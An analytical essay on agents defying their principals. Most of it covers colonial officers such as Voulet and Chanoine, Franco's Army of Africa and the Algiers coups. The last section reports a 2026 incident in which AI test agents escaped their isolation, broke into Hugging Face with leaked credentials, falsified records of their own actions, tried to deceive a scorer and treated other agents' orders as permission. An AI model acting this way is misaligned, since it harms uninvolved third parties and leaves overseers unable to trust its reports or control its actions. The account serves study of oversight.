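Nearly all the officers described so far obeyed once their governments insisted. Frere sailed home when London recalled him, Ellenborough gave up his post, and Trotha dropped his shooting order after days of defiance. A government that could count on such obedience would have little to fear from its frontier officers, however badly they treated the people they conquered.

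Some colonial officers also fought the governments that employed them. In July 1899 a superior officer came to take over Captain Paul Voulet's command in what is now Niger, and Voulet had him shot. In the twentieth century, Spanish and French colonial armies turned against their governments in Madrid and Paris. These men had already used great violence on outsiders, but that does not by itself show that the earlier violence led them to rebel.

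### The Voulet–Chanoine mission, 1898–99

Voulet and his deputy, Julien Chanoine, had taken Ouagadougou, in today's Burkina Faso, for France in 1896. They returned to a hero's welcome in Paris, the historian Bertrand Taithe writes in *The Killer Trail*. In January 1898 Voulet offered the minister of colonies a plan to march from Senegal to Lake Chad. According to a review of Taithe's book in the London Review of Books, the two men's orders were deliberately vague. Voulet and Chanoine were to put the country between the Niger and the lake under French protection, but the minister declined to tell them what route to take or how to treat local rulers.

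Voulet asked for 270 regular soldiers, machine guns and a mountain gun. The government wanted to conquer cheaply and gave him far fewer men, so he recruited irregulars and rewarded them with captives. By early 1899 the column had about 600 soldiers, 600 to 800 porters, 200 women, 100 slaves and eight or nine Europeans, and it needed 40 tons of water a day. The governor of French West Africa, Jean-Baptiste Chaudié, had warned the minister in writing that hunger would drive such a column to pillage and that Voulet would have to use force to keep his porters. The government let the mission go ahead despite the warning, which makes this a clear case of reckless delegation.

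Chaudié was right. The column demanded more food and cattle from villages than the inhabitants could spare. If they hesitated, the soldiers burned the village, killed the men, and raped or carried off the women. In January 1899, at Sansané Haoussa, on the Niger, the soldiers killed 101 men, women and children. At Lougou in April, a local queen, Sarraounia Mangou, put up the hardest resistance the column had met. In early May it reached the town of Birnin Konni, where it carried out its largest massacre.

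By then one of Voulet's own officers, Lieutenant Péteau, had exposed him. Péteau had told Voulet in January that he wanted to leave, and Voulet dismissed him for lack of discipline and enthusiasm. In February Péteau described the killings in a letter to his fiancée. She took it to her member of parliament, who forwarded it to the minister of colonies, Antoine Guillain, and the newspaper *Le Matin* published the allegations. In April Guillain telegraphed French Sudan, today's Mali, to order an investigation, and three days later he telegraphed again to order the arrest of both captains if the reports proved true.

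The governor there gave the job to Lieutenant-Colonel Arsène Klobb, who set out on 25 April with about fifty soldiers. The massacre at Birnin Konni happened two weeks later, and Klobb took eleven weeks in all to catch up with the mission. He followed a trail of burnt villages and hanged women. Even so, he wrote that he would do what he could "to prevent a scandal". He meant to send the captains back and let the mission continue.

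On 10 July Klobb sent a letter ahead to tell Voulet that he had lost his command. Voulet replied that he had 600 guns to Klobb's fifty, and hid the letter from all his officers except Chanoine. Four days later, near the village of Dankori, Klobb walked towards Voulet in full uniform, having ordered his own men not to shoot. Voulet threatened his soldiers with a pistol until they fired and killed Klobb.

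Voulet then told his officers that he was an outlaw and no longer French. He said he would found "a strong impregnable empire" with 600 men devoted to him, and that France would have to offer a great deal if it wanted to negotiate. Chanoine joined him, but the other officers decided to go back to French Sudan.

On 16 July an informer warned Voulet that his 600 men were about to mutiny. He shot the informer for telling him too late, then lectured the soldiers on obedience while firing at them. They shot back and killed Chanoine. Voulet escaped into the dark, and a sentry killed him the next morning as he tried to get back into the camp. In another version, from The New Republic's *Heart of Darkness*, the soldiers shot Voulet in his tent and Chanoine charged at them shouting "France! France!"

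Voulet had weapons, ammunition and no superior within reach, but his authority over his soldiers still depended on France. They had served him because they believed he represented a power that would reward them and let them go home. After he renounced France, that authority lasted two or three days.

The mission continued after Voulet's death. Lieutenant Pallier took command and captured the city of Zinder on 30 July. Lieutenant Paul Joalland and Octave Meynier, who had been Klobb's second-in-command, went on to Lake Chad, where they met two other French columns. In April 1900 the combined force killed Rabah, the slave-raiding ruler whom Voulet had set out to defeat. Joalland and Meynier both became generals. With the two rebels gone, the French government still gained nearly everything it had sent them to get.

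### How many people the column killed

Estimates of the death toll at Birnin Konni alone range from 400 to 15,000. *France signals willingness to discuss reparations for colonial massacres in Niger*, by Eromo Egbejule in the Guardian, gives about 400 killed in one day. Meynier saw more than a thousand corpses there, and *Colonne Voulet-Chanoine*, by the journalist Rémi Carayol (2025), gives a toll of a thousand or more. Niger's prime minister told the United Nations in 2025 that mass graves in the town held over 7,000, according to TRT World's *Niger leader tells UNGA France must 'remember and recognise its crimes'*. The town's present sultan told the film-maker Rob Lemkin, in *In May Jirgui*, that the column killed between 7,000 and 15,000 people over six days.

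Some of the gap may come from counts that cover different periods. A man who had watched the attack from the town wall at age thirteen told a Nigerien historian in 1979 that the French stayed for thirteen days and killed people throughout. Lemkin's *What France owes to Niger* reports this testimony and a memoir by one of the attackers, who said burying the dead took five days.

Lemkin says the whole expedition killed more than 20,000 people. He helped to bring a legal claim on behalf of the victims' descendants, and the sultan and the prime minister also speak for the injured side. The officers who left the lower figures had at least as strong an interest in a low count as they have in a high one. A cautious minimum is about 2,000, the sum of the dead at Sansané Haoussa, about 300 at Dioundiou, a thousand at Birnin Konni and the 600 inhabitants of Koran-Kalgo, all of whom a French dispatch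 reported killed. The real total must be higher, because this leaves out every village for which nobody recorded a figure, but nobody can say how much higher. The descendants' own group considers an exact count impossible.

### What moved Paris to act

The death of the French officer Klobb cannot explain the order to arrest Voulet, because Guillain gave that order almost three months earlier. Klobb's death did help make the affair notorious. The government published the news of his killing and of the atrocities together in August 1899, and the press was outraged. His death also overshadowed the African deaths for a long time. In *Marche dans les sillons ensanglantés de la colonisation française*, an opinion piece in Niger's state newspaper, Farmo (2026) recalls generations of Nigerien schoolchildren close to tears over the "drama of Dankori" and objects that it was really a quarrel between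 two French invaders.

Trespass on British territory is a more plausible motive. An agreement of June 1898 had assigned the territory of Sokoto to Britain, and a few months later Britain and France came close to war over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile. Voulet's route ran through land on the British side of the line, and Lemkin places the worst of the killing there. The French government had just backed down over Fashoda and had good reason to worry about this. But in his telegram, as Taithe quotes it, Guillain dwells on murdered women and children, severed hands and heads on sticks, and does not mention Britain. The massacre he named first had taken place at Sansané Haoussa, in French territory. Perhaps he thought it unwise to put concerns about Britain in a telegram, but the surviving text gives the atrocities as his reason.

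Even so, officials did not act on knowledge of the atrocities alone. According to The New Republic, missionaries, outpost commanders and Voulet's own subordinates wrote to Paris to complain at each stage of the march. The arrest order came only when the reports reached the press. The Dreyfus affair, in which the army had convicted a Jewish officer of treason on false evidence, was then dividing France, and some newspapers were ready to print almost anything against the army. The London Review of Books's reviewer thinks Voulet and Chanoine might have got away with it if they had eluded Klobb and the scandal had stayed within colonial circles. Guillain wrote that the captains could not continue "without a great shame for France". As in the Congo, a European government acted because publicity had made cruelty to Africans damaging to it.

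### Two madmen, or ordinary practice?

Nearly everything known about Voulet's last days comes from officers who had marched with him for six months. Taithe warns that they may have contrived the story, because they needed to put all the blame on two dead men. By the time the French authorities arrived, somebody had destroyed Klobb's papers and the captains' notes and photographs. Half a century later, the historian Jean Suret-Canale found many of the official files empty. Hélène Blais's *Quel récit historique pour les violences coloniales ?* (2026) describes a similar problem with the conquest of Algeria, where the only available archives are those of the people who carried out the massacres.

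The speech about an African empire deserves some suspicion because it made Voulet a traitor and the officers who refused to follow him patriots. No account disputes the killing of Klobb, so we can say with confidence that Voulet used deadly force to avoid losing his command. It is much harder to tell whether he had ambitions beyond that or made them up on the spot because he could never go home.

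An official inquiry, which closed in 1902, blamed "soudanite", a madness supposedly caused by the heat. The mission's doctor never called Voulet insane. The historian Camille Lefebvre, whom Carayol quotes, regards the killings as amplified versions of ordinary practices. Other French columns also lived off the land, fired volleys at civilians and burned villages. Taithe similarly argues, according to Times Higher Education, that governments hide "common practice" when they condemn "moments of excess". Voulet had already ordered summary executions at Ouagadougou, and they did not harm his career.

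His conduct on the way to Lake Chad shocked some French officers and missionaries, so it went beyond what they considered normal. But if Lefebvre and Taithe are even roughly right, many officers did similar things on a smaller scale and never fired on a superior. Cruelty to Africans is then a poor predictor of rebellion, since few of the officers who committed it rebelled.

Unlike Napier, Voulet faced arrest by his own government. Submitting would have meant disgrace at the least, and possibly a firing squad. Napier never had to choose whether to submit or resist, because Parliament thanked him for conquering Sind. A government that ratifies everything its officers do will never find out which of them would resist being stopped. Similarly, a company that has never tried to shut down its AI agent hasn't found out whether the agent would resist.

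### The descendants' complaint and France's reply

The people of Birnin Konni had no way to complain to Paris in 1899. Their descendants tried in 2021, when four communities submitted a claim to the United Nations. Hosseini Tahirou Amadou, a history teacher in Dioundiou, and Lemkin had developed the claim from their research for a documentary film. The communities asked France to acknowledge what had happened, apologize and open its archives in Aix-en-Provence, where few Nigeriens can afford or get permission to go. In April 2025 Bernard Duhaime, the UN's special rapporteur on truth and justice, raised the matter with the French government, supported by eight other rapporteurs.

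In its reply of 19 June 2025, France neither admitted nor denied the killings, Egbejule reports. It argued that a state is responsible only for breaking obligations that bound it at the time, and that the treaties in question came later. That is a standard rule of international law, but it doesn't address a request to open an archive. France also said it was open to dialogue with the Nigerien authorities and to cooperation on looted objects. The Guardian's headline presented this as willingness, whereas Carayol, in *The bloody 19th-century military mission that still sours relations*, wrote that Paris had flatly refused. Carayol's account seems closer. Relations between the two governments broke down after Niger's military coup in July 2023, and a French diplomatic source told Carayol that nothing further would happen.

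Duhaime noted that nobody from the mission had ever been held accountable for the killings. In one respect, France treated the two rebels better than their victims. Until independence in 1960, the colonial authorities required the town of May Jirgui, where the mutineers had killed the two men, to look after their graves. According to Farmo, the column threw some 200 people into a nearby well the day after Klobb's death. A Nigerien government committee retracing the route in November 2026 found the well under a heap of rubbish. Local women cleared it, and the town now plans a memorial.

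### Spain's Army of Africa in 1936

Voulet's rebellion failed within days, but one by a colonial army with better support could get much further. Spain had ruled northern Morocco as a protectorate since 1912 and fought a long war against the people of the Rif mountains. In 1921 Rif fighters destroyed a Spanish army around Annual and killed at least 8,000 men. Spain reconquered the region with French help over the next six years, and its aircraft dropped mustard gas on villages and markets.

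The war gave Spain its only large force with recent combat experience. The core of this Army of Africa was the Spanish Legion, which recruited volunteers from Spain and abroad, and the Regulares, Moroccan soldiers under Spanish officers. The army's officers had won quick promotion in the field, and Francisco Franco became a general at thirty-three. Many of them despised politicians in Madrid, whom they blamed for Annual. They also had reason to think rebellion was fairly safe. José Sanjurjo, a general famous for his service in Morocco, attempted a coup in 1932. A court sentenced him to death, but the government commuted the sentence, and an amnesty freed him less than two years later.

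Government ministers were the first to bring the Army of Africa's methods to mainland Spain. In October 1934 coal miners in Asturias rose against the government, and the war minister sent in the Legion and the Regulares, with Franco directing operations from Madrid. The troops looted, raped and shot prisoners, and the mining families of Asturias were their victims. The troops were obeying the lawful government, so the cabinet had not lost control of them.

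On 17 July 1936 the same army rebelled against the Republic. The conspirators in Morocco began by arresting their commander-in-chief, Agustín Gómez Morato, who had stayed loyal, and they later executed other officers who refused to join. Most of these loyal officers had served in the same colonial war, so serving in it did not determine which side an officer took.

Franco had more than 30,000 good soldiers in Africa, but at first he could not ship them to Spain because the crews of most Spanish warships had overpowered their rebel officers and were patrolling the strait. Hitler and Mussolini sent transport planes, which carried thousands of men from Morocco to Seville in the first large military airlift. From there the columns marched towards Madrid, killing prisoners and suspected opponents in the towns they took. In *Deadly Embrace* (2002), the historian Sebastian Balfour traces much of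 this brutality to habits that officers had learned in Morocco.

Franco escaped his dependence on Madrid by finding other governments to supply him. He also needed the rebels who had seized Seville and much of northern Spain, and even with this help he took nearly three years to win. He then ruled until his death in 1975. For the metropole, this is the worst outcome in the colonial record. Moroccans did not gain from it either. Tens of thousands of them, many driven by hunger, fought in Spain for the army that had bombed their villages a decade earlier.

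### Algiers in May 1958 and April 1961

France's army in Algeria brought down one French regime and, within three years, tried and failed to bring down the next. Several of the same generals took part both times. The army had been fighting the National Liberation Front, which wanted Algerian independence, since 1954. In January 1957 the government gave General Jacques Massu's paratroopers police powers in Algiers, and they broke the Front's network there with mass arrests, torture and secret killings.

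Commanders also learned that the government in Paris would accept actions it had not authorized. In October 1956 the army forced down an aircraft carrying Ahmed Ben Bella and other leaders of the Front. The prime minister, Guy Mollet, had not known of the plan, but he kept the prisoners. In February 1958 French planes bombed the Tunisian village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef and killed about seventy people. The government had not ordered this attack either, but it defended the men who carried it out.

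On 13 May 1958 a crowd of European settlers stormed the government building in Algiers because they feared that a new cabinet would negotiate with the Front. Massu became the head of a "committee of public safety", and the commander-in-chief, Raoul Salan, soon called for Charles de Gaulle to return to power. Paratroopers from Algeria occupied Corsica on 24 May, and officers prepared to land troops near Paris but never had to do so. The government doubted that its police and home army would fight for it, and on 1 June the National Assembly voted de Gaulle into office by 329 to 224.

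The 1958 crisis only partly resembles Louis Napoleon's coup of 1851, which the army of Algeria backed, though the reviewer in the London Review of Books calls the parallel almost exact. Louis Napoleon was already president and seized full power from inside Paris. In 1958 the pressure came from overseas, and the Assembly still took the final vote, though under threat.

De Gaulle then disappointed the officers who had helped him by moving towards Algerian self-determination, and 75 percent of voters approved that policy in January 1961. On the night of 21 April, Maurice Challe, a former commander-in-chief in Algeria, and two other retired generals seized Algiers with a regiment of Foreign Legion paratroopers. Salan joined them. As in 1958, they had experienced troops and many sympathetic officers, but this coup collapsed in four days.

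Ordinary soldiers did much to defeat the coup. Most of the French troops in Algeria were conscripts who wanted to go home. On 23 April de Gaulle broadcast an appeal forbidding them to obey the rebels, and many heard it on transistor radios in their barracks. Some units then refused orders or locked up officers who supported the coup, and air force crews flew transport planes to France so that the generals could not use them. Radio was better for this than the telegraph that Hicks Beach had wanted for controlling Frere, because it let de Gaulle speak to the soldiers without going through their officers.

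The generals could not offer the conscripts the homes and families they had in France. Voulet's soldiers had turned on him for a similar reason. But in 1958 the army had asked for a leader whom much of the French public also wanted, so soldiers did not have to choose between their officers and their country.

Salan later led the Secret Army Organization, which tried to stop Algerian independence with bombings and shootings. Most of the people it killed were Algerians, even though the generals' quarrel was with the French government.

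### Japan's Kwantung Army from 1931

Japan's case is more ambiguous, because its Kwantung Army in Manchuria repeatedly overrode the cabinet but never marched on Tokyo. The army guarded a leased territory and a railway in north-eastern China. In June 1928 one of its colonels, Kōmoto Daisaku, blew up the train of the region's Chinese ruler, Zhang Zuolin, and killed him. The prime minister had promised the emperor a proper punishment, but the army refused to hold a court-martial and only removed Kōmoto from active duty, and the prime minister resigned.

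In 1931 officers of Japan's Kwantung Army staged an explosion on the railway near Mukden, blamed Chinese soldiers and began to conquer Manchuria. The cabinet wanted to contain the fighting, but the Japanese commander in Korea sent troops across the border without the emperor's permission. The next day the cabinet agreed to pay for them.

The conquest of Manchuria made it much harder for politicians to resist the army. In October 1931 officers in Tokyo plotted to kill the cabinet and install a military government, partly to support their colleagues in Manchuria. The ringleader got about three weeks' confinement. In May 1932 young naval officers and army cadets murdered the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and the courts were lenient with them too. In February 1936 some 1,400 soldiers occupied central Tokyo and killed several senior statesmen. This time the emperor insisted on suppressing the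 rebels, and the state executed nineteen people. The rebels came from the Tokyo garrison, and in Manchuria the head of the Kwantung Army's military police, Tōjō Hideki, arrested their sympathizers.

Tōjō became prime minister in 1941 by appointment. Japan's constitution made this kind of rise possible because commanders answered to the emperor rather than the cabinet, and the army could bring down a government by refusing to supply a war minister. The conquest of Manchuria gave the army prestige, and officers learned from it that they could gain by disobeying orders. But the army also had a legal route to power, which Voulet and Challe lacked, and it took over most government decisions without having to overthrow the government.

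### Does colonial violence return home?

Aimé Césaire, a poet and politician from Martinique, argued in *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950) that colonization brutalizes the colonizer. He thought that each time Europeans accepted a massacre or torture in a colony, they became a little more capable of accepting it anywhere. He regarded Nazism as this violence coming back to Europe like a boomerang. In his view, Europeans could not forgive Hitler because he had used on white people methods they had previously kept for Arabs, Indians and Africans.

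Hannah Arendt argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that Europeans in Africa had learned to treat race as the basis of politics and to rule by decree through officials who did not answer to the people they governed. Carl Peters was one of her examples. On her account, totalitarian movements later combined these two lessons in Europe, though she also gave great weight to antisemitism, the decline of the nation-state and the upheaval after the First World War.

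Some officers who fought in colonial wars later turned on their own governments. Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck served on Trotha's staff in the Herero war, and Hermann Ehrhardt fought in the same war as a young naval officer. In March 1920 Ehrhardt's brigade marched into Berlin and drove out the elected government in the Kapp Putsch, which Lettow-Vorbeck supported. A general strike ended the putsch within days. The historian Jürgen Zimmerer has argued for a broader continuity between the genocide in South West Africa and Nazi rule in eastern Europe, pointing to similar ideas of race and living space.

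In "Hannah Arendt's Ghosts" (2009), Robert Gerwarth and Stephan Malinowski reply that such links are too weak to explain Nazism. Britain and France had much larger empires and also committed colonial massacres, but neither built anything like Auschwitz. Germany had lost all its colonies by 1919, and most of the men who carried out Nazi crimes had never served in a colony. The First World War and its aftermath were far closer experiences for most of them.

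Isabel Hull doubts that the violence began in the colonies. In *Absolute Destruction* (2005), she traces Trotha's campaign to a German military culture that had formed in European wars and aimed at total victory regardless of the consequences. The New Republic notes that Taithe is sympathetic to the view that Europeans took their brutality to Africa with them. He had earlier written about the Paris Commune, the city government that the French army crushed in 1871, killing perhaps 20,000 people, though the historian Robert Tombs has since argued for fewer than half that number. But the Commune is an imperfect test of this view, because Marshal MacMahon, who commanded the troops that crushed it, had just spent six years as governor-general of Algeria. By then French violence had been spreading in both directions between France and Algeria for forty years.

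I would distinguish agents turning on their own government from a government bringing colonial methods home itself, since the boomerang image covers both. Spanish ministers brought such methods home in Asturias. In October 1961 the Paris police killed Algerian demonstrators, with estimates ranging from dozens to more than 200. Their chief, Maurice Papon, had run a region of Algeria during the war. In neither case had an agent turned on its principal, and in Paris the victims were again mostly colonized people. Césaire's claim is strongest for this kind of return. It gives citizens a reason to worry about what their government does abroad, even if its officers are obedient.

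When a colonial army rebels against its own government, it doesn't always bring colonial violence home. In April 1974, Portuguese officers who had fought for years in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon, largely to end those wars. Their coup was nearly bloodless and led to democracy in Portugal and independence for the colonies. The wars had given the officers weapons, comrades and a grievance against the government, but these did not determine what they would do with power.

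### Why these cases give no rate

Nearly all the officers who rebelled had committed colonial violence earlier, but we can infer very little from this about how likely a violent officer was to rebel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 officers exceeded their orders over a century, and that five of them, and no other officers, later took up arms against their governments. Every rebel would then have exceeded his orders, but only one in 200 of the officers who exceeded their orders would have rebelled.

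Even that figure could mislead a government that wanted to know whether it could stop an officer. Suppose it accepted or ignored what 950 of the 1,000 had done and tried to remove the other 50. If the five rebels were all among those 50, one in ten of the officers it tried to remove fought back. Nobody knows the real numbers. Anderson's data record how territories changed hands, not what became of the officers, so they supply neither rate.

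The Army of Africa's strength could also explain its part in the 1936 rebellion. It was by far Spain's best force, and any serious plotters would have wanted it, whether or not its officers had gassed villages in the Rif. Testing whether harming outsiders made rebellion more likely would require comparing these officers with others who had similar troops and grievances but had not committed such violence. It would be hard to find enough such officers because the violence was so common.

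Most officers who exceeded their orders are not known to have rebelled. Those who did rebel show that officers can go from killing outsiders to attacking their own government, and that a government may not find out which officers will do so until it tries to remove them.

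## Outsiders harmed by AI agents in 2026, and what agents owe them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the test and no say over the agents. Investigators can follow this break-in more closely than historians can follow any colonial conquest, because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they went and OpenAI kept the records. The break-in is therefore a good case for asking whether agents that harm an outsider are serving their principal or defying it.

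### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI runs such tests before it releases a model to decide what safeguards the model needs. It switches off some existing safeguards during the test because they would hide what the model can do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never meant to release. OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

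OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of these agents on 7 July. It meant each to work alone and without internet access, but some got around both restrictions. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR, which assesses the risks of AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

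Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, according to OpenAI's technical report. They took complete control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists, and its staff worked around the clock. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

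The attack also harmed other people. The agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. They also used 14 Hugging Face login credentials that had leaked onto the internet. The published accounts give little information about the customer or the owners of the credentials, and mention them mainly to explain how the agents reached Hugging Face.

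### What OpenAI had authorized

OpenAI had not authorized any of this. Each agent had instructions to attack only the program it had been given, through the intended flaw, and a warning that any other method would fail. The agents' reasoning shows that they understood. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

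The cyberattack exercise that CSIRO describes is a less clear case because the testers had told the models to attack. A model that did not know the systems were real would have been following its instructions, but the one that had evidence they were real and continued had a much weaker excuse.

At Hugging Face, agents also took orders from each other. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. But the second agent had no authority over Hugging Face either, so it could not give permission. Some of the confusion may have come from training, since OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents on certain tasks.

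A few agents refused to take part, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the attack "clearly unethical" before it left. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. When one agent proposed politely emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. The agent that vetoed it appears to be the same one that had found the leaked credentials and first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers.

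OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

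Whether this was reckless depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. Somebody at OpenAI had seen part of the danger in May, but the company says that the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. If that is true, "negligent" describes the company better than "reckless". But OpenAI is the only source for what its leaders knew, because the METR and Redwood inquiry did not cover the company's safeguards or its handling of the warnings.

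### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how their work would be scored, so that they could fool the scorer. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would examine the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Many of them also had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Early reports had assumed that the agents were stealing answers, and Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test.

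The evidence includes an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, while 21 mentioned helping other agents. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. These figures are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. OpenAI still names looking up solutions online as a primary driver, but on either account the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

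It is hard to call this loyalty. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do by the intended route. An agent faithful to that purpose would have reported that its task was impossible, and the report would have been useful, since ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. No agent alerted a human to what the others were doing, and only three to six considered it. Lugard slanted his reports to London, but many of these agents worked on falsifying the underlying records of their actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained such falsifications, all of which looked like small experiments. The agents were targeting the automated scorer, but humans rely on the same records.

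A Congo official who met his rubber quota at least delivered what Leopold wanted. These agents are more like a hypothetical official who found no rubber in his district and raided a mission station to learn how the auditors checked his accounts.

"Seeking power" describes what the agents did better than it explains why they did it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classifies the case as unauthorized resource acquisition and goal misgeneralization, in which a model carries a goal from its training into situations where it no longer matches what the developers intended. The agents certainly acquired resources. The best evidence for a broader interest in power is that some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials because these might be useful to the "collective". Some even ended their own runs early to gain information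 for the rest.

Even so, their reasoning usually connected the access to the test. When Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, the remaining agents that the investigators quote noticed that their credentials no longer worked, and waited or told the others. None of them treated the loss of access as something to fight. But the independent inquiry only covered events up to that date. Over the next six days, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The inquiry did not examine their motives in that period, or whether they would have done something worse if they had needed to.

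### One act, two injured parties

The agents harmed an outsider and also undermined the test run by their principal, OpenAI. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 35 of them impossible, and a model can honestly solve 40. OpenAI should see a score of 40. If the model submits faked flags for the other 60 and the scorer accepts them, OpenAI sees a score of 100, with credit for 35 tasks that nobody could have solved. It might then impose safeguards the model doesn't need, or distrust the test and learn nothing from it.

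The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had obtained a flag, but the agents thought it did and were trying to deceive it. As the investigators understand it, the agents could have submitted their faked flags on the first evening and received full marks.

The hypothetical conquest in the discussion of loyal agents was worthwhile for a government that cared little about outsiders. But OpenAI, the principal in this case, gained nothing from the break-in and would have forbidden it even if it had cared only about itself.

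OpenAI also reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It locked away the research model, paused one kind of training for models it intended to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold on 26 August. Its agents had also caused the outage of 4 July and broken into its research cluster, so OpenAI was exposed to its agents in a way that Peel never was to Napier.

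OpenAI and Hugging Face both stood to lose from the breach, so better control by OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI later ran its monitoring system over the agents' recorded reasoning and found that, had the system been running on these tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was assessing its own product in hindsight, but the finding is plausible because so many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. The same control would do much less for an outsider if the developer profited from the harm, and this case offers no evidence about how a developer would respond to a break-in that made it money.

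### Why OpenAI disowned what its agents had done

Peel's cabinet deplored the conquest of Sind but kept the territory, whereas OpenAI disowned its agents' conduct and published an account of it. Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in. It did not know whose system it was, and said it had informed the police. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on the 19th, connected it with Hugging Face on the 20th, and went public on the 21st. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

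OpenAI had little to gain by keeping anything, and its victim could defend its own interests. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, AI tools to analyse it, and an audience of AI developers around the world. By contrast, nobody in Sokoto could have published a rebuttal of Lugard's telegram within the week. So OpenAI's candour is less evidence than it seems of how developers will treat weaker outsiders.

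Someone who never notices an intrusion depends on the developer to find it and admit to it. In May, OpenAI's agents used six leaked Hugging Face credentials to set up pages on the site. OpenAI described this smaller intrusion in its August report, after the much larger break-in had led it to search its records.

OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts from the agents with outside investigators, but it agreed on the questions with them beforehand and could remove confidential material from what they published. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

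The nearest thing to colonial ratification may have happened during training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced elaborate forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. One agent, asked to recreate a software package, obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high score. Colonial officers also learned that overreach could be rewarded, but in their case a minister had at least decided to keep the province. In training, an automatic grader rewarded the cheating because the finished work looked right.

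OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward an agent for recognizing that a task is broken, and for asking or stopping. This sensible change could protect outsiders even if the graders don't mention them, because an agent that stops when its task is impossible has less reason to look for help on somebody else's servers.

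### What an agent owes people who never hired it

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that aligning an agent with a single user leaves out the harm it may do to others. He imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any website it likes, when it should seek the user's consent, and who should be liable if harm occurs. The user's preferences might settle the first two questions, but they are a poor guide to what the agent may do to others. The user might be delighted with an agent that earned the money by frightening pensioners into buying useless alarms, and training it to understand the user better would not protect the pensioners.

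Kolt therefore wants AI agents to serve a wider range of interests, a principle he calls inclusivity. He adds two other principles, visibility and liability, because he doubts the usual remedies for bad agents will work on AI. AI agents are hard to punish, and they may also be hard to monitor because people can't interpret their decisions and they act so quickly and at such large scale.

Desai, who teaches law, and Riedl, who teaches computer science, are more optimistic in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026). They point out that agency law covers third parties as well as principals and agents. They want engineers to use it as a list of harms to avoid, and also to train AI systems to meet one of its central demands, that an agent be loyal and free of conflicts of interest. They do not want courts to treat software as a human employee.

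The law protects outsiders by limiting an agent's loyalty to its principal. In American common law, an agent has a duty to obey only lawful instructions, and an order from the principal is no defence for harming somebody else. If an employer tells a driver to ram a competitor's van, and he does it, the competitor can sue both of them. The driver owes the competitor the same duties he would owe anyone if he had no employer, including not to injure, steal from or defraud him, but he does not owe him loyalty.

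For AI, this means a user should not be able to switch off an agent's duties to other people, because the user has no right to waive them. This adds some detail to the earlier conclusion that outsiders need a limit on the agent that the principal cannot remove. These duties would also have covered Hugging Face, regardless of OpenAI's instructions.

Such limits are difficult to build well. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety rules, meant to protect outsiders like Hugging Face from hackers, blocked the work. The company had to submit the attackers' commands, and the models could not tell a victim from an intruder. It used GLM-5.2 instead, which it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a suitable model ready in advance, but did not take the incident as an argument against safety rules.

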